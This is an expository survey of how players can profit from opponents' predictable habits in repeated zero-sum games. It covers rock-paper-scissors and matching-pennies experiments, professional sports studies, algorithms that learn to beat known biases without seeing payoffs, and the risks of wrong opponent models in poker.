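Exploiting a bias can earn an opponent almost nothing, even when the bias is statistically certain. Camerer and colleagues therefore judge a theory partly by its "economic value", which is how much more a player would have earned by best-responding to the theory's predictions.

For habits in rock-paper-scissors, Brockbank and Vul give a formula for what the best response would earn. Sort the rounds into situations, such as "after a win" and "after a loss". In each situation, find the reply that earns the most against the opponent's observed mixture, and then average those earnings over the situations:

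earnings = sum over situations c of P(c) × [highest expected payoff of any reply in c]

Their example shows why a measure of randomness can't replace this calculation. An opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10% loses 0.5 per round to a player who always chooses paper. If the opponent instead plays paper 10% of the time and scissors 30%, Shannon entropy, the standard measure of randomness, stays the same. Paper is still the best reply, but it earns only 0.3 per round.

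A hide-and-seek game that Eliaz and Rubinstein discuss shows how much a player can gain by exploiting a bias. One player hides a treasure in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A, A, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium, the seeker finds the treasure 25% of the time. In data from a teaching website, 36% of 1,129 hiders chose the third box, probably because it is neither at an edge nor the odd one out, and 47% of 1,116 seekers looked there. If these hiders and seekers were paired at random, the seekers would find the treasure in about 29% of games. Always opening the third box would have raised that to 36%. Hiders could have gained even more by always using the first box, which only 10% of seekers opened.

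### Rock-paper-scissors in groups of six

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) is the best-known laboratory study of the game. The researchers divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, and a computer randomly paired its members anew for each round. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. When a win pays 2, the game is the ordinary zero-sum version with 1 added to every payoff.

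The overall frequencies were close to equilibrium: 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors. Wang and colleagues suggest that rock may have led because its button was on the left. The order of the moves was less random. Students repeated their last move more often than they shifted in either direction. Zhou (2016), in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, reports that they were most likely to repeat after a win and least likely after a loss, with ties in between. When a win paid at least 2, losers tended to shift to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, as a myopic best responder does. For example, they shifted from rock to scissors after losing to paper. Blum and Dutz describe the shift in the reverse order, from rock to paper to scissors, so a player who relied on their description would choose the wrong reply.

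Each group's play also tended to drift from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then back to rock, completing a circuit about every 35 rounds. Wang and colleagues reproduced this with a model in which each student's next move depends only on whether they won, tied or lost the last round. For the zero-sum version of the game, the model predicted 0.026 circuits per round, close to the groups' average of 0.027. A model in which students reacted only to their own last move predicted almost no circuits.

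In the model, the group drifts even if no individual prefers one direction of change to the other, as long as winners and losers differ in how often they repeat their moves. A player therefore can't count on a single opponent to follow the circuit.

### What a group average hides

Averages can also hide habits that a player could exploit. Suppose a third of people play like the half-rock opponent, another third favour paper in the same way, and the rest favour scissors. The group average is uniform, so no first move has a positive expected payoff against a stranger. But once a player has learned which kind of opponent it faces, the best response earns 0.25 per round.

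The students in Wang and colleagues' data differed more in how often they played rock than chance alone would explain. If every student had chosen uniformly at random, the standard deviation of their individual shares of rock over 300 rounds would have been about 2.7 percentage points. In the zero-sum groups it was 7 points, and the shares ranged from 14% to 60%. A player who always chose paper would earn about 0.04 per round against the average student. Against a student one standard deviation more inclined towards rock, the same player would earn about 0.145 per round, assuming the student split the remaining moves evenly between paper and scissors.

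Constant re-pairing gave the students little chance to study one another. Zhou expected weaker habits in fixed pairs, where both players see the whole history and have more reason to be unpredictable. Brockbank and Vul analysed data from 58 fixed pairs who played 300 rounds each and still found several kinds of habits, including some that depended on several earlier events. The more complex habits call for caution because dividing 300 rounds among many situations leaves few rounds in each, which makes even a perfectly random player seem to have habits.

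The opponent may also affect how randomly a person plays. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), nine people played 108 matches against one another, and a few of their 216 sequences were more complex than any that people had produced against a random number generator. A few extreme sequences from nine people are weak evidence for a general effect.

### Guessers and misleaders

Eliaz and Rubinstein had fixed pairs of New York University students play 24 rounds of matching pennies. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin. Each win paid 50 cents, and players could see the full history. In the main version, the player who wanted to match was called the "guesser" and the other the "misleader". Other versions changed the names and the order of play, but the second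 player never saw the first player's choice before choosing.

| Version | Pairs | Matching player chose | Rounds won by matching player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser and misleader | 55 | Second | 52.6% |
| Guesser and misleader | 29 | First | 48.6% |
| Even and odd | 29 | Second | 54.2% |
| Even and odd | 26 | First | 52.1% |

Eliaz and Rubinstein conclude that the player who wants to match has an advantage regardless of who chooses first. They suggest that matching a predicted move is mentally easier than choosing its opposite, and that the word "guesser" encourages people to look for patterns. Across the four versions, the matching player won 52.0% of 3,336 rounds, a little over two standard errors above half. But the advantage was statistically significant only when that player chose second, and guessers who chose first won slightly less than half of their rounds. These results are reasonable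 evidence of some advantage, but weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

An edge this small can matter under other rules. If the winner is the first to lead by eight points, a player who wins 52.6% of rounds wins the match 70% of the time.

The students tended to repeat their choices rather than alternate too much. In the main version, misleaders repeated their last choice 55% of the time and guessers 57%. A guesser who always bet that the misleader would repeat would have won about 55% of rounds instead of 52.6%, and earned roughly 30 cents more over the match. A misleader who always bet that the guesser would repeat would have won 57% instead of 47.4%, and earned about $1.15 more. Both figures assume that the other player's habits would not have changed.

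Guessers also showed a win-stay tendency, repeating 61% of the time after a success and 53% after a failure. Knowing about this difference would not have earned a misleader anything extra, because both figures are above half and the best reply is to bet on repetition either way.

The players also could not easily have discovered these habits during the match. Over 24 rounds, the repetition rate of someone who chooses by tossing a fair coin has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. It takes about 400 rounds to distinguish a 55% rate from a 50% rate at two standard errors. The next table applies the break-even formula for Hedge to the habits measured in the two experiments. For matching pennies, Hedge chooses between two experts, one that bets on repetition and one that bets on a change.

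| Habit | Best response earns per round | Hedge's break-even horizon | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average student's preference for rock | 0.04 | 1,373 | 300 |
| Preference for rock one standard deviation above average | 0.145 | 105 | 300 |
| Misleaders' repetition | 0.10 | 139 | 24 |
| Guessers' repetition | 0.14 | 71 | 24 |

A player who already knows an opponent's habit can profit from it from the first few rounds on, whereas the game may end before a player who has to learn the habit can use it.

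### O'Neill's card game

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment designed as a fair test of equilibrium theory. Two players each choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both choose the joker or if they choose different number cards, and the second player wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both play the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20%, and the first player wins 40% of rounds. O'Neill concluded that the results confirmed the theory. But James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalyzed his data in 1990 and, as Eliaz and Rubinstein report, found significant correlations between individual players' successive choices.

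The two findings are compatible, because a win rate is a poor test of whether players are choosing well. In Eliaz and Rubinstein's data from people who played the game once on the teaching website, first players won 40.3% of games, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. But second players chose the joker 44% of the time, so a first player who always chose it would have won 44% of games. First players also chose the joker too often, and a second player who always chose the three would have won about 66% of games instead of 60%. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall win rate.

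### Whether professionals do better

Students playing for small sums may have little practice and little reason to concentrate. Researchers have also studied professional athletes, who play zero-sum games for a living, using two tests. The first test is whether a player's actions succeed equally often. If they don't, the player could gain by using the more successful one more. The second is whether each choice is independent of earlier ones, since any dependence helps the opponent predict the next choice.

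Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, examined serves to the left and right in ten major tennis matches. The two directions won points at similar rates, as equilibrium requires, but servers changed direction more often than they would have if they had chosen at random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, studied 1,417 football penalty kicks and found that players had similar success rates across directions and did not switch direction too often.

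Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt (2009) reached the opposite conclusion in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, using more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both alternated too much. Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting these errors could give a baseball team up to two extra wins a season and a football team more than half a win.

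Sample size explains much of the disagreement, because a small study that finds no departure from equilibrium can rule out only large departures. Suppose a tennis player wins 65% of points when serving to one side and 60% when serving to the other. After 40 serves to each side, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the five-point gap would usually go undetected. With 100,000 serves to each side, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

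Servers and pitchers alternate too much and penalty takers do not, possibly because a server or pitcher chooses again within a minute and remembers the last choice clearly, while a penalty taker may wait weeks between kicks. A fastball may also make the next pitch harder to hit. If so, it is worth more than its immediate result suggests, and pitchers may be making a smaller mistake than it seems.

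The studies suggest that professionals play close to equilibrium but keep small habits that an opponent can profit from only over very many plays. The direction of the bias depends on the setting. Servers and pitchers alternate too much, while the students in both laboratory games repeated too much, so an opponent model that assumed the gambler's fallacy would have lost money against the students.

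### Language models asked to be random

Language models learn from human writing, and some have picked up people's difficulty with producing random sequences. In *How Random Is Random?*, Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to generate coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias the researchers tested for, often more strongly than people do, while the older GPT-3.5 was closer to random. All three models are now old, and because they differed from one another, we shouldn't assume that a newer one has any particular bias.

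A model's bias also depends on how it is prompted. When it writes a whole sequence, it may even out its choices more than chance would, because its earlier answers are in context. If it answers the same question each time without its earlier answers in context, it may choose one option too often, which is easier to exploit. The model can avoid both problems by using a random number generator if it has access to one.

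## Algorithms that beat a known bias

The habits in these experiments were only tendencies. If an opponent always follows one of them and the player knows which one, ordinary rock-paper-scissors is easy to win, because the player can predict each move and play whatever beats it. Blum and Dutz made the problem harder by hiding the payoffs. Their player sees the opponent's moves but never finds out who won a round, and it still wins nearly every round.

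### Playing without seeing the payoffs

Blum and Dutz consider symmetric zero-sum games in which both players have the same n actions. Each round ends in a win, a tie or a loss, worth 1, 0 and −1. Every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The opponent knows which action beats which and follows a deterministic rule. When the rule allows several moves, the opponent chooses among them using a fixed order of the actions. The player knows the rule but not the payoffs or the order.

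Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game of this kind. With three actions, each must beat one of the other two and lose to the other. That leaves only the ordinary game and its reverse, in which rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock.

Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010) introduced the idea of hiding the payoffs in *Playing Games Without Observing Payoffs*, where they asked how well a player can do by copying its opponent. One of their examples is a new company that imitates an established rival's advertising because it can't easily measure what its own adverts achieve. Simply repeating the opponent's last move fails against a clever opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can win every round after the first by playing whatever beats its own last move. Copying the opponent's overall frequencies can also go badly. If the opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and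 then paper for 100, the copier loses about 70 of the second 100 rounds.

Their "copycat" algorithm copies more carefully. In a symmetric game, rock against paper and paper against rock have opposite payoffs, whatever those payoffs are, so they cancel if each happens equally often. For each pair of actions i and j, the algorithm tracks the imbalance:

D(i, j) = rounds with player on j and opponent on i − rounds with player on i and opponent on j

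It treats D as the payoff table of an imaginary game and plays an equilibrium strategy of that game. The imaginary game is itself symmetric and zero-sum, so the player can secure an average of at least zero in it. This keeps the imbalances small. If we square the imbalance of every pair and add up the squares, the sum grows by at most 1 per round on average, so it averages at most T after T rounds. As there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, the total payoff is on average no further from zero than

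n × √(T/2)

For rock-paper-scissors, this is 67 points over 1,000 rounds. Feldman notes in *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* that the player doesn't need to know how many actions the game has. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) extend the method to games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face next. They run a separate copycat in each situation and prove a lower bound of the same order as their guarantee.

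The limit of 67 points applies to gains as well as losses, so copycat draws against an expert but does little better against anyone else. Against the half-rock opponent, it averages at most 67 points in 1,000 rounds, while always playing paper averages 250.

### Why a correct prediction can still lose

To do better, the player has to predict the opponent's next move and also find out what beats it. Prediction is the easier task. Blum and Dutz give a general method that starts with every combination of a possible payoff table and a possible tie-breaking order. Each combination implies a next move for the opponent. The player predicts the move implied by the most combinations, then discards every combination that was wrong. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining combinations. With ten actions, there are about 10²⁸ combinations, but the player makes at most 93 wrong predictions.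 The method is far too slow to run at that size, so Blum and Dutz also design faster ones for particular biases.

An example from their paper shows why prediction isn't enough. The game has six actions: rock, paper, scissors and three others, which we can call X, Y and Z. The opponent is a myopic best responder, who answers X with scissors, Y with paper and Z with rock. The player has settled on a payoff table that fits everything the opponent has done. According to this table, X beats rock, Y beats scissors and Z beats paper, so the player repeats X, Y, Z:

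| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Player | X | Y | Z |
| Payoff the player expects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual payoff | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The same three rounds then repeat indefinitely. Every prediction is correct, so the player never has a reason to revise its table, yet it never wins. The opponent's replies show what beats X, Y and Z, but the player would have to play rock to see what beats it. A successful algorithm therefore has to try moves to gain information.

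Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, found another reason that predicting an opponent may not be enough to win. In their game "contract", the player earns 1 only if both sides play 1. No move earns anything when the opponent plays 0, so the player has to bring the opponent into a state where it plays 1. One of their opponents plays 1 only if the player has passed up a payoff at certain points in the recent past. A player who takes every payoff soon stops earning, but their algorithm alternates between passing up payoffs and collecting them, and earns at least half of the maximum. Blum and Dutz avoid this difficulty by requiring that every action can be beaten by some other action. Once their player knows which actions beat which, it can win against any move it predicts.

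### The algorithms and their bounds

The table lists the opponents that Blum and Dutz analyse and the most rounds the player can fail to win against each. For the last two, the player may also lose or tie some later rounds because of wrong predictions.

| Opponent | Rule | Rounds not won | 3 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best responder | Best response to the player's last move | n + 1 | 4 | 11 |
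| Gambler's fallacy player | Best response to the player's least-used move | 3n − 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (tie-stay) | Repeat after a win or tie, otherwise take the next action in a fixed order | n² − n + 2 | 8 | 92 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (tie-shift) | Repeat after a win, otherwise take the next action in a fixed order | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 13 | 181 |
| Follow-the-leader | Action with the highest total payoff against all the player's past moves | (3ⁿ + 1)/2, plus errors | 14 | 29,525 |
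| Highest average payoff | Action with the best average result in the rounds when the opponent used it | (n − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) + 4ⁿ⁻¹, plus errors | 30 | 271,351 |

Against the myopic best responder, the player tries each action once and records the opponent's next move. After n + 1 rounds it has a complete list of what beats what. From then on it uses the list to predict the opponent's reply to its own last move, plays the action that beats that reply, and wins every round. In rock-paper-scissors, the player cycles through scissors, paper and rock, in that order.

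The gambler's fallacy player takes more steering, because it replies to whichever move the player has used least. The player can make any move the least-used one by playing all the others first. In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Play rock, paper and scissors once each. In round 3, scissors is the only unused move, so the opponent's reply, rock, must beat scissors.
2. Play each move once more, with rock last. In round 6, rock is the least-used move, so the opponent's reply, paper, must beat rock.
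3. Play rock and paper, which leaves scissors as the least-used move again.
4. Play paper for ever.

The next table follows the match, assuming that the opponent considers rock first, then paper, then scissors when several moves are equally "due".

| Round | Player's past uses of rock, paper, scissors | Move the opponent thinks is due | Opponent | Player | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Paper | Rock | −1 |
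| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | Scissors | Paper | −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | Scissors | Rock | Scissors | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | Rock | Paper | Paper | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | Rock | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | Rock | Paper | Rock | −1 |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2 | Rock | Paper | Rock | −1 |
| 8 | 3, 2, 2 | Paper | Scissors | Paper | −1 |
| 9 | 3, 3, 2 | Scissors | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 10 | 3, 4, 2 | Scissors | Rock | Paper | 1 |

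The player is five points down after eight rounds, level after thirteen, and 987 points up after a thousand. Each time the player plays paper, scissors remains its least-used move, so the opponent stays on rock. A different tie-breaking order would change some of the early results, but not those of rounds 3 and 6 or of any round from 9 onwards. The player spends most of the first eight rounds learning the rules of the game. Someone who already knew them could play rock, then paper, and win with paper from round 3 onwards.

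A win-stay lose-shift opponent reveals the result of each round by staying or shifting. Against the tie-shift version, the player first makes the opponent shift through all its actions and notes their order. The player then holds one action until the opponent repeats a move. This opponent repeats only after a win, so the repeated move beats the held action. If the opponent goes through all its actions without repeating, the last one is the winning move. After doing this for every action, the player can win a round, which makes the opponent shift to the next action in its order. The player can predict that action and beat it, and can keep winning this way for the rest of the match.

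Follow-the-leader, also known as fictitious play, takes many more rounds to study because of its long memory. Suppose the player has made N moves and wants to see what beats a new one. The action that beats it may lose to all N earlier moves, while another action beats them all. The player then has to play the new move for 2N + 1 rounds to close a gap of 2N points and break a possible tie. It therefore plays its first action once, its second 3 times, its third 9 times, and so on. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, playing each action for m rounds is enough. With ten actions and a memory of five rounds, the player needs 51 rounds instead of 29,525.

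The player then has to predict which action is leading. Each wrong prediction shows that one action had a higher total than another, which rules out some of the possible payoff tables. The ellipsoid method, a standard way of searching a shrinking region, limits these errors to the order of n⁴ log(nr) in a match of r rounds. The player therefore fails to win O(3ⁿ + n⁴ log(nr)) rounds in total, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". This is a small share of a very long match, but even with a constant of 1, the second term is about 650 for three actions and 1,000 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors the player can do much better than this bound. Once it knows what beats what, only six tie-breaking orders remain possible, and the halving method finds the right one after at most two errors.

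### When some wins are worth more than others

Winning every round is the best possible result here because all wins are worth the same. When wins differ in value, a player may do better by giving up some rounds to set up a larger win. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a small non-zero-sum example. A player facing a follow-the-leader opponent earns 1 per round if it always takes the best immediate payoff. If it alternates between its two actions instead, it earns nothing in one round and a large prize in the next, which averages 5 per round if the prize is 10.

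Finding the best such plan can be extremely hard. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even in zero-sum games, getting within any constant factor of the best possible payoff against follow-the-leader is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every game unless P = NP. In their proof, the opponent becomes vulnerable to one enormous loss only if the player's earlier moves encode a solution to a logic puzzle, so finding the most profitable moves would solve the puzzle.

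Finding the best plan is difficult when a game has many actions. When there are only a few, a computer can find it by working through every possible set of counts, since the opponent's next move depends only on the counts. Three actions and 1,000 rounds give about 168 million sets. The same method works if the opponent chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the counts, as long as the player knows the rule.

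### What the opponent's moves cannot reveal

Some opponents are easy to predict but impossible to exploit without seeing payoffs. Blum and Dutz's simplest example is an opponent who always plays the same action. The opponent's moves don't depend on what the player does, so they reveal nothing about which action beats them. The player can copy the opponent and tie every round, but can't be sure of winning any. If the player could see its own payoffs, it could find a winning action by trying each action once.

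In their second example, a player knows that the opponent follows one of two rules but not which. The opponent is either a myopic best responder in ordinary rock-paper-scissors or a "myopic worst responder", who plays the move that loses to the player's last one, in the reversed game. Both answer rock with paper, because paper beats rock in the ordinary game and loses to rock in the reversed one, and their replies to paper and scissors also match. The player can predict either opponent perfectly, but a move that wins against one loses against the other. Its payoffs in the two cases always add up to zero, so no strategy can guarantee a positive average. Seeing the payoff from a single win or loss would tell the player which opponent it faces.

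In most real contests the players know who won, so neither example is evidence that biases are safe. Both examples show how much Blum and Dutz's algorithms depend on an opponent who reacts to the player in a known way, because the player learns about the game only from those reactions.

### Choosing from a list of biases

A player may know only that the opponent has one of several biases. This makes prediction only slightly harder, because the halving method can include every possible rule, and doubling the number of rules adds at most one error. Learning which actions beat which is simple if every rule eventually produces a best response to an action that the player keeps repeating. If c repetitions are always enough, cn + 1 rounds suffice. Otherwise, the player may have to identify the rule first. For example, it can distinguish the two versions of win-stay lose-shift by forcing a tie and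 seeing whether the opponent stays.

Ahmadi and colleagues extend this to any list of rules that depend only on how often the player used each action in the last m rounds. If the rules are deterministic, the player can choose m moves that would lead to different responses under at least two of the rules. The opponent's response then eliminates at least one, and the player repeats this until one rule remains. This takes roughly m rounds per rule, or about 15 rounds for five rules with a memory of three. The player can then compute the best plan against the remaining rule.

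Rules that involve chance are harder to rule out, because one surprising move doesn't disprove them. For these, Ahmadi and colleagues have the player try the best plan against each candidate rule and gradually favour the plans with the highest payoffs. They assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that the player sees its own payoffs, and that there is a "blank" action that gives both sides 0 and can clear the opponent's memory. The player then earns at least half of the best possible total, minus a shortfall that grows like the square root of the match length. This guarantee can be weak. If we rescale rock-paper-scissors so that a loss is worth 0, a tie ½ and a win 1, half of the maximum is ½ per round, which uniform play earns anyway.

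Even a correct list may not help if the opponent's exploitable habits appear only after moves that are hard to find. Freund and colleagues studied opponents who choose each move by flipping a biased coin. The bias depends on the opponent's hidden state, which changes in response to the player's moves. They give an efficient algorithm for learning nearly optimal play when random moves would soon reach every state. But if the opponent becomes exploitable only after one exact sequence of 20 choices between two moves, the player may have to try about a million sequences.

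### Opponents who follow a bias only some of the time

Blum and Dutz leave biases that involve chance to future work, and these are the kind that people have. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors follows its bias with probability q in each round and otherwise plays uniformly at random. A player who always beats the biased move wins 1 when the opponent follows the bias and averages 0 when it doesn't, so

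average payoff per round = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

As q falls, the winnings shrink in proportion, but the difficulty of learning what beats what grows much faster. When the player waits for a best response to one of its moves, the right reply appears with probability q + (1 − q)/3, and each wrong one with probability (1 − q)/3. The last column of the table shows roughly how many replies the player needs before the right one leads a given wrong one by two standard errors.

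| Opponent follows its bias | Average payoff per round | Chance that one reply is right | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 75% of the time | 0.75 | 83% | 3 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 67% | 10 |
| 25% of the time | 0.25 | 50% | 44 |
| 10% of the time | 0.10 | 40% | 276 |

The people in the experiments were only weakly predictable. A guesser who repeats 57% of the time in matching pennies behaves like someone who follows the rule "always repeat" in 14% of rounds and tosses a coin in the rest. Against such a player, an algorithm that relies on a single reply will often draw the wrong conclusion. The halving method is even more fragile, because one random move can permanently eliminate the correct rule. Even against an opponent that follows its bias 90% of the time, the method has about a 75% chance of eliminating the correct rule within twenty rounds.

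A player who knows the payoffs can more robustly run Hedge with one expert for each bias on the list. A wrong prediction then lowers an expert's weight but doesn't remove the expert. With eight biases, regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 64, so the player's expected total is at least 1,000q − 64 points if one of the eight is correct. That guarantees an expected profit when q is above about 6.5%. If none of the biases is present, the player loses at most 64 points on average. The list can include the gambler's fallacy, which depends on the whole match, so no rule based on the last few moves can capture it.

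Real opponents may also abandon a bias once it makes them lose. In the worked example, the gambler's fallacy opponent loses 992 rounds in a row while waiting for scissors, and a person would probably give up much sooner. If the opponent stops after 20 straight losses and switches to scissors, the player using the algorithm is then 15 points ahead. That player loses the lead in the next 15 rounds and keeps losing, because the algorithm's last step is to play paper forever.

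## What goes wrong when the opponent model is wrong

A model of an opponent can become wrong when the opponent changes strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player might keep choosing paper after the opponent has switched from rock to scissors. A model can also be wrong from the start, because the player has seen too few rounds or assumed the wrong kind of behaviour. Opponents can also mislead the player by deliberately creating a false pattern. More data fixes the problem of too few rounds, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption, and a long record can make the player slower to notice that the opponent has changed.

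### Too few rounds

Suppose a player suspects that the opponent favours rock. If the opponent actually plays uniformly, the share of rock over n rounds has a standard error of about 0.47/√n. An excess of rock over one third reaches two standard errors after

n = 8 / (9 × excess²)

rounds. The half-rock opponent's excess is one sixth, so n is 32. For an excess of two percentage points, n is about 2,200. By then, someone who had known about the smaller bias from the start would have earned about 67 points.

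Even 32 rounds is optimistic, because the test requires at least 16 rocks and an opponent who plays rock half the time reaches that number in only 57% of 32-round stretches. A player who doesn't know which move to suspect will also get false alarms, since about 11% of opponents who choose uniformly at random will play one of the three moves at least 16 times. If one opponent in ten plays rock half the time and the rest choose uniformly, nearly two thirds of those who pass the test are uniform opponents.

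Poker needs far more data because luck affects each hand so much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a small bet (the fixed stake in the early betting rounds) per hand. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, put the standard deviation of a single hand at about 6,000 of these units, so confirming an edge of 10 units at two standard errors takes about 1.4 million hands.

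They also tested how much data a useful model needs. Their opponent was an overly aggressive program that a perfect response could beat by at most 28 units per game. Their method lets a player choose how much to trust its model. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, more trust made the player easier to exploit and less profitable. Even with a million games, the strategies built with the most trust in the model did very well against the model but markedly worse against the real opponent, because they were fitted to the model's errors.

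The choice of games also mattered. A million games that the opponent had played against itself were useless for this method because they contained no data on situations the opponent avoids. In those situations, the model defaulted to predicting that the opponent would always call (match the current bet). Records of games against a player who never folded worked much better, because that player forced the opponent into more situations. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, instead fill such gaps with an equilibrium strategy and move away from it only as observations accumulate.

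### The wrong kind of model

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows how a player can become certain of something false. The player considers three possible opponents and updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

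The real opponent plays uniformly, which is the average of the three candidates. But Bayes' rule compares how well each candidate explains the record by itself, and A does this slightly better than C and much better than B. If the three start out equally likely and the moves appear in equal numbers, the player gives A a probability of 99.8% after 300 rounds, and this keeps rising as more rounds follow the same pattern. The player then chooses scissors every time, expecting to gain 0.2 per round but averaging zero.

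A uniform opponent doesn't punish this mistake, but other mistakes can lose points even to an opponent who looks harmless. Hedge loses about 15 points in 1,000 rounds to an opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order, because it leans slightly toward the move that would have scored best so far. Fictitious play commits fully to that move. After each of the opponent's rocks, it plays paper twice, tying with paper and then losing to scissors, so it ends the match about 333 points down on average.

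A player with a wrong model can still choose well. In another of Ganzfried's examples, the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but the player's closest candidate model has the opponent playing it 50% of the time. Paper is the best response in both cases, so the error doesn't lower the player's expected payoff.

His experiments with Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, support the same conclusion. He generated 100 opponents at random and gave each modelling method 3,000 hands against each of them. Three methods that considered only ten candidate strategies ended up earning between 0.537 and 0.557 per hand. A perfect best response would have earned 0.576, while the equilibrium strategy best suited to each opponent earned only 0.173. The conditions were favourable because the opponents never changed and came from the same distribution as the candidates. Randomly generated opponents also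 make large mistakes, which a rough model is enough to exploit.

### An opponent who changes

Suppose the half-rock opponent switches after 200 rounds to playing scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. The best response is now rock, and paper loses 0.25 per round. A player who counts every past move has seen 100 rocks, 50 papers and 50 scissors, and will typically need about 100 more rounds before rock looks better than paper. By then the player has lost 25 of the 50 points won earlier. In general, the delay is half as long as the old habit lasted.

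Forgetting old rounds lets the player react faster. If it counts only the last 32 rounds, it typically changes its reply after about 11. But 32 rounds are barely enough to reveal that an opponent plays rock half the time. Detecting a bias of two percentage points takes a window of about 2,200 rounds, which makes the reaction slow again, so a player that only counts can't both adapt quickly and detect small biases.

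Conitzer and Sandholm's (2007) more cautious algorithm adapts while the other players' strategies appear fixed and otherwise returns to an equilibrium strategy computed in advance.

### Poker programs facing the wrong opponent

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how well a strategy built for one opponent does against others. They built a response to each of seven poker programs of the time, all since surpassed. They typically watched a program play about five million hands, counted how often it took each action in each situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. They then played each response against all seven programs and CFR5, a program close to equilibrium.

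The table gives the winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Player | Against its intended opponent | Best result against another program | Worst result | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −85 | −231 | −129 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | 330 | −23 | −97 | −14 |
| Response to A60 | 2,170 | −305 | −701 | −142 |
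| Response to A80 | 1,048 | −231 | −557 | −148 |
| Response to S1239 | 106 | 105 | −89 | 3 |
| Response to S1399 | 118 | 75 | −109 | −11 |
| Response to S2298 | 33 | 51 | −50 | 2 |
| CFR5 | – | 123 | 0 | 56 |

Each response beat its intended opponent by more than CFR5 did but did worse than CFR5 on average. CFR5 lost to none of the programs, and its score of zero came from playing itself. CFR5 beat A60, a failed experiment, by 93, yet A60 defeated all six responses built for other programs. A best response to one opponent doesn't guard against weaknesses in its own play that this opponent fails to exploit, and even a poor player may happen to exploit them.

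Switching between responses helped only a little. Johanson and colleagues gave a player the responses to four of the programs and had it choose among them based on its results during 1,000-hand matches. The player did better on average than CFR5 against those four programs, but only because it won so much from A80. It did worse than CFR5 against the other three, and poorly against two outside programs for which it had no model.

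Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a best response to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse than expected. In rock-paper-scissors, if none of the model's three probabilities is off by more than one percentage point, the predicted payoff of always playing paper is off by at most 0.02. The poker results show that the error may have to be very small. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method, run for different lengths of time, but the response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the response built for S1239 won 106. The response to S1239 lost 32 to S2298, a third program of the same family.

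### How sure a player needs to be

The table also shows when a best response is worth the risk. Let q be the probability that the model is right. Compared with equilibrium play, the response gains some amount if the model is right and loses some amount if it is wrong. It is better on average when q × gain is larger than (1 − q) × loss, which means

q > loss / (gain + loss)

Suppose a player is using the response to PsOpti4, and if the opponent isn't PsOpti4, it is A80. Using CFR5 as the stand-in for equilibrium play:

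| | Response to PsOpti4 | Response to A60 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent if the model is wrong | A80 | PsOpti4 |
| Gain if right | 137 − 36 = 101 | 2,170 − 93 = 2,077 |
| Loss if wrong | 41 + 231 = 272 | 36 + 442 = 478 |
| Probability needed | 73% | 19% |

The A60 response loses more when the model is wrong, but it requires much less confidence in the model because the possible gain is about twenty times as large. PsOpti4 played close to equilibrium, so even a response built for it could add little to what CFR5 already won. The confidence thresholds don't depend much on which other program the opponent actually is. If it is equally likely to be any of the other seven, the thresholds are about 69% for the PsOpti4 response and 20% for the A60 response.

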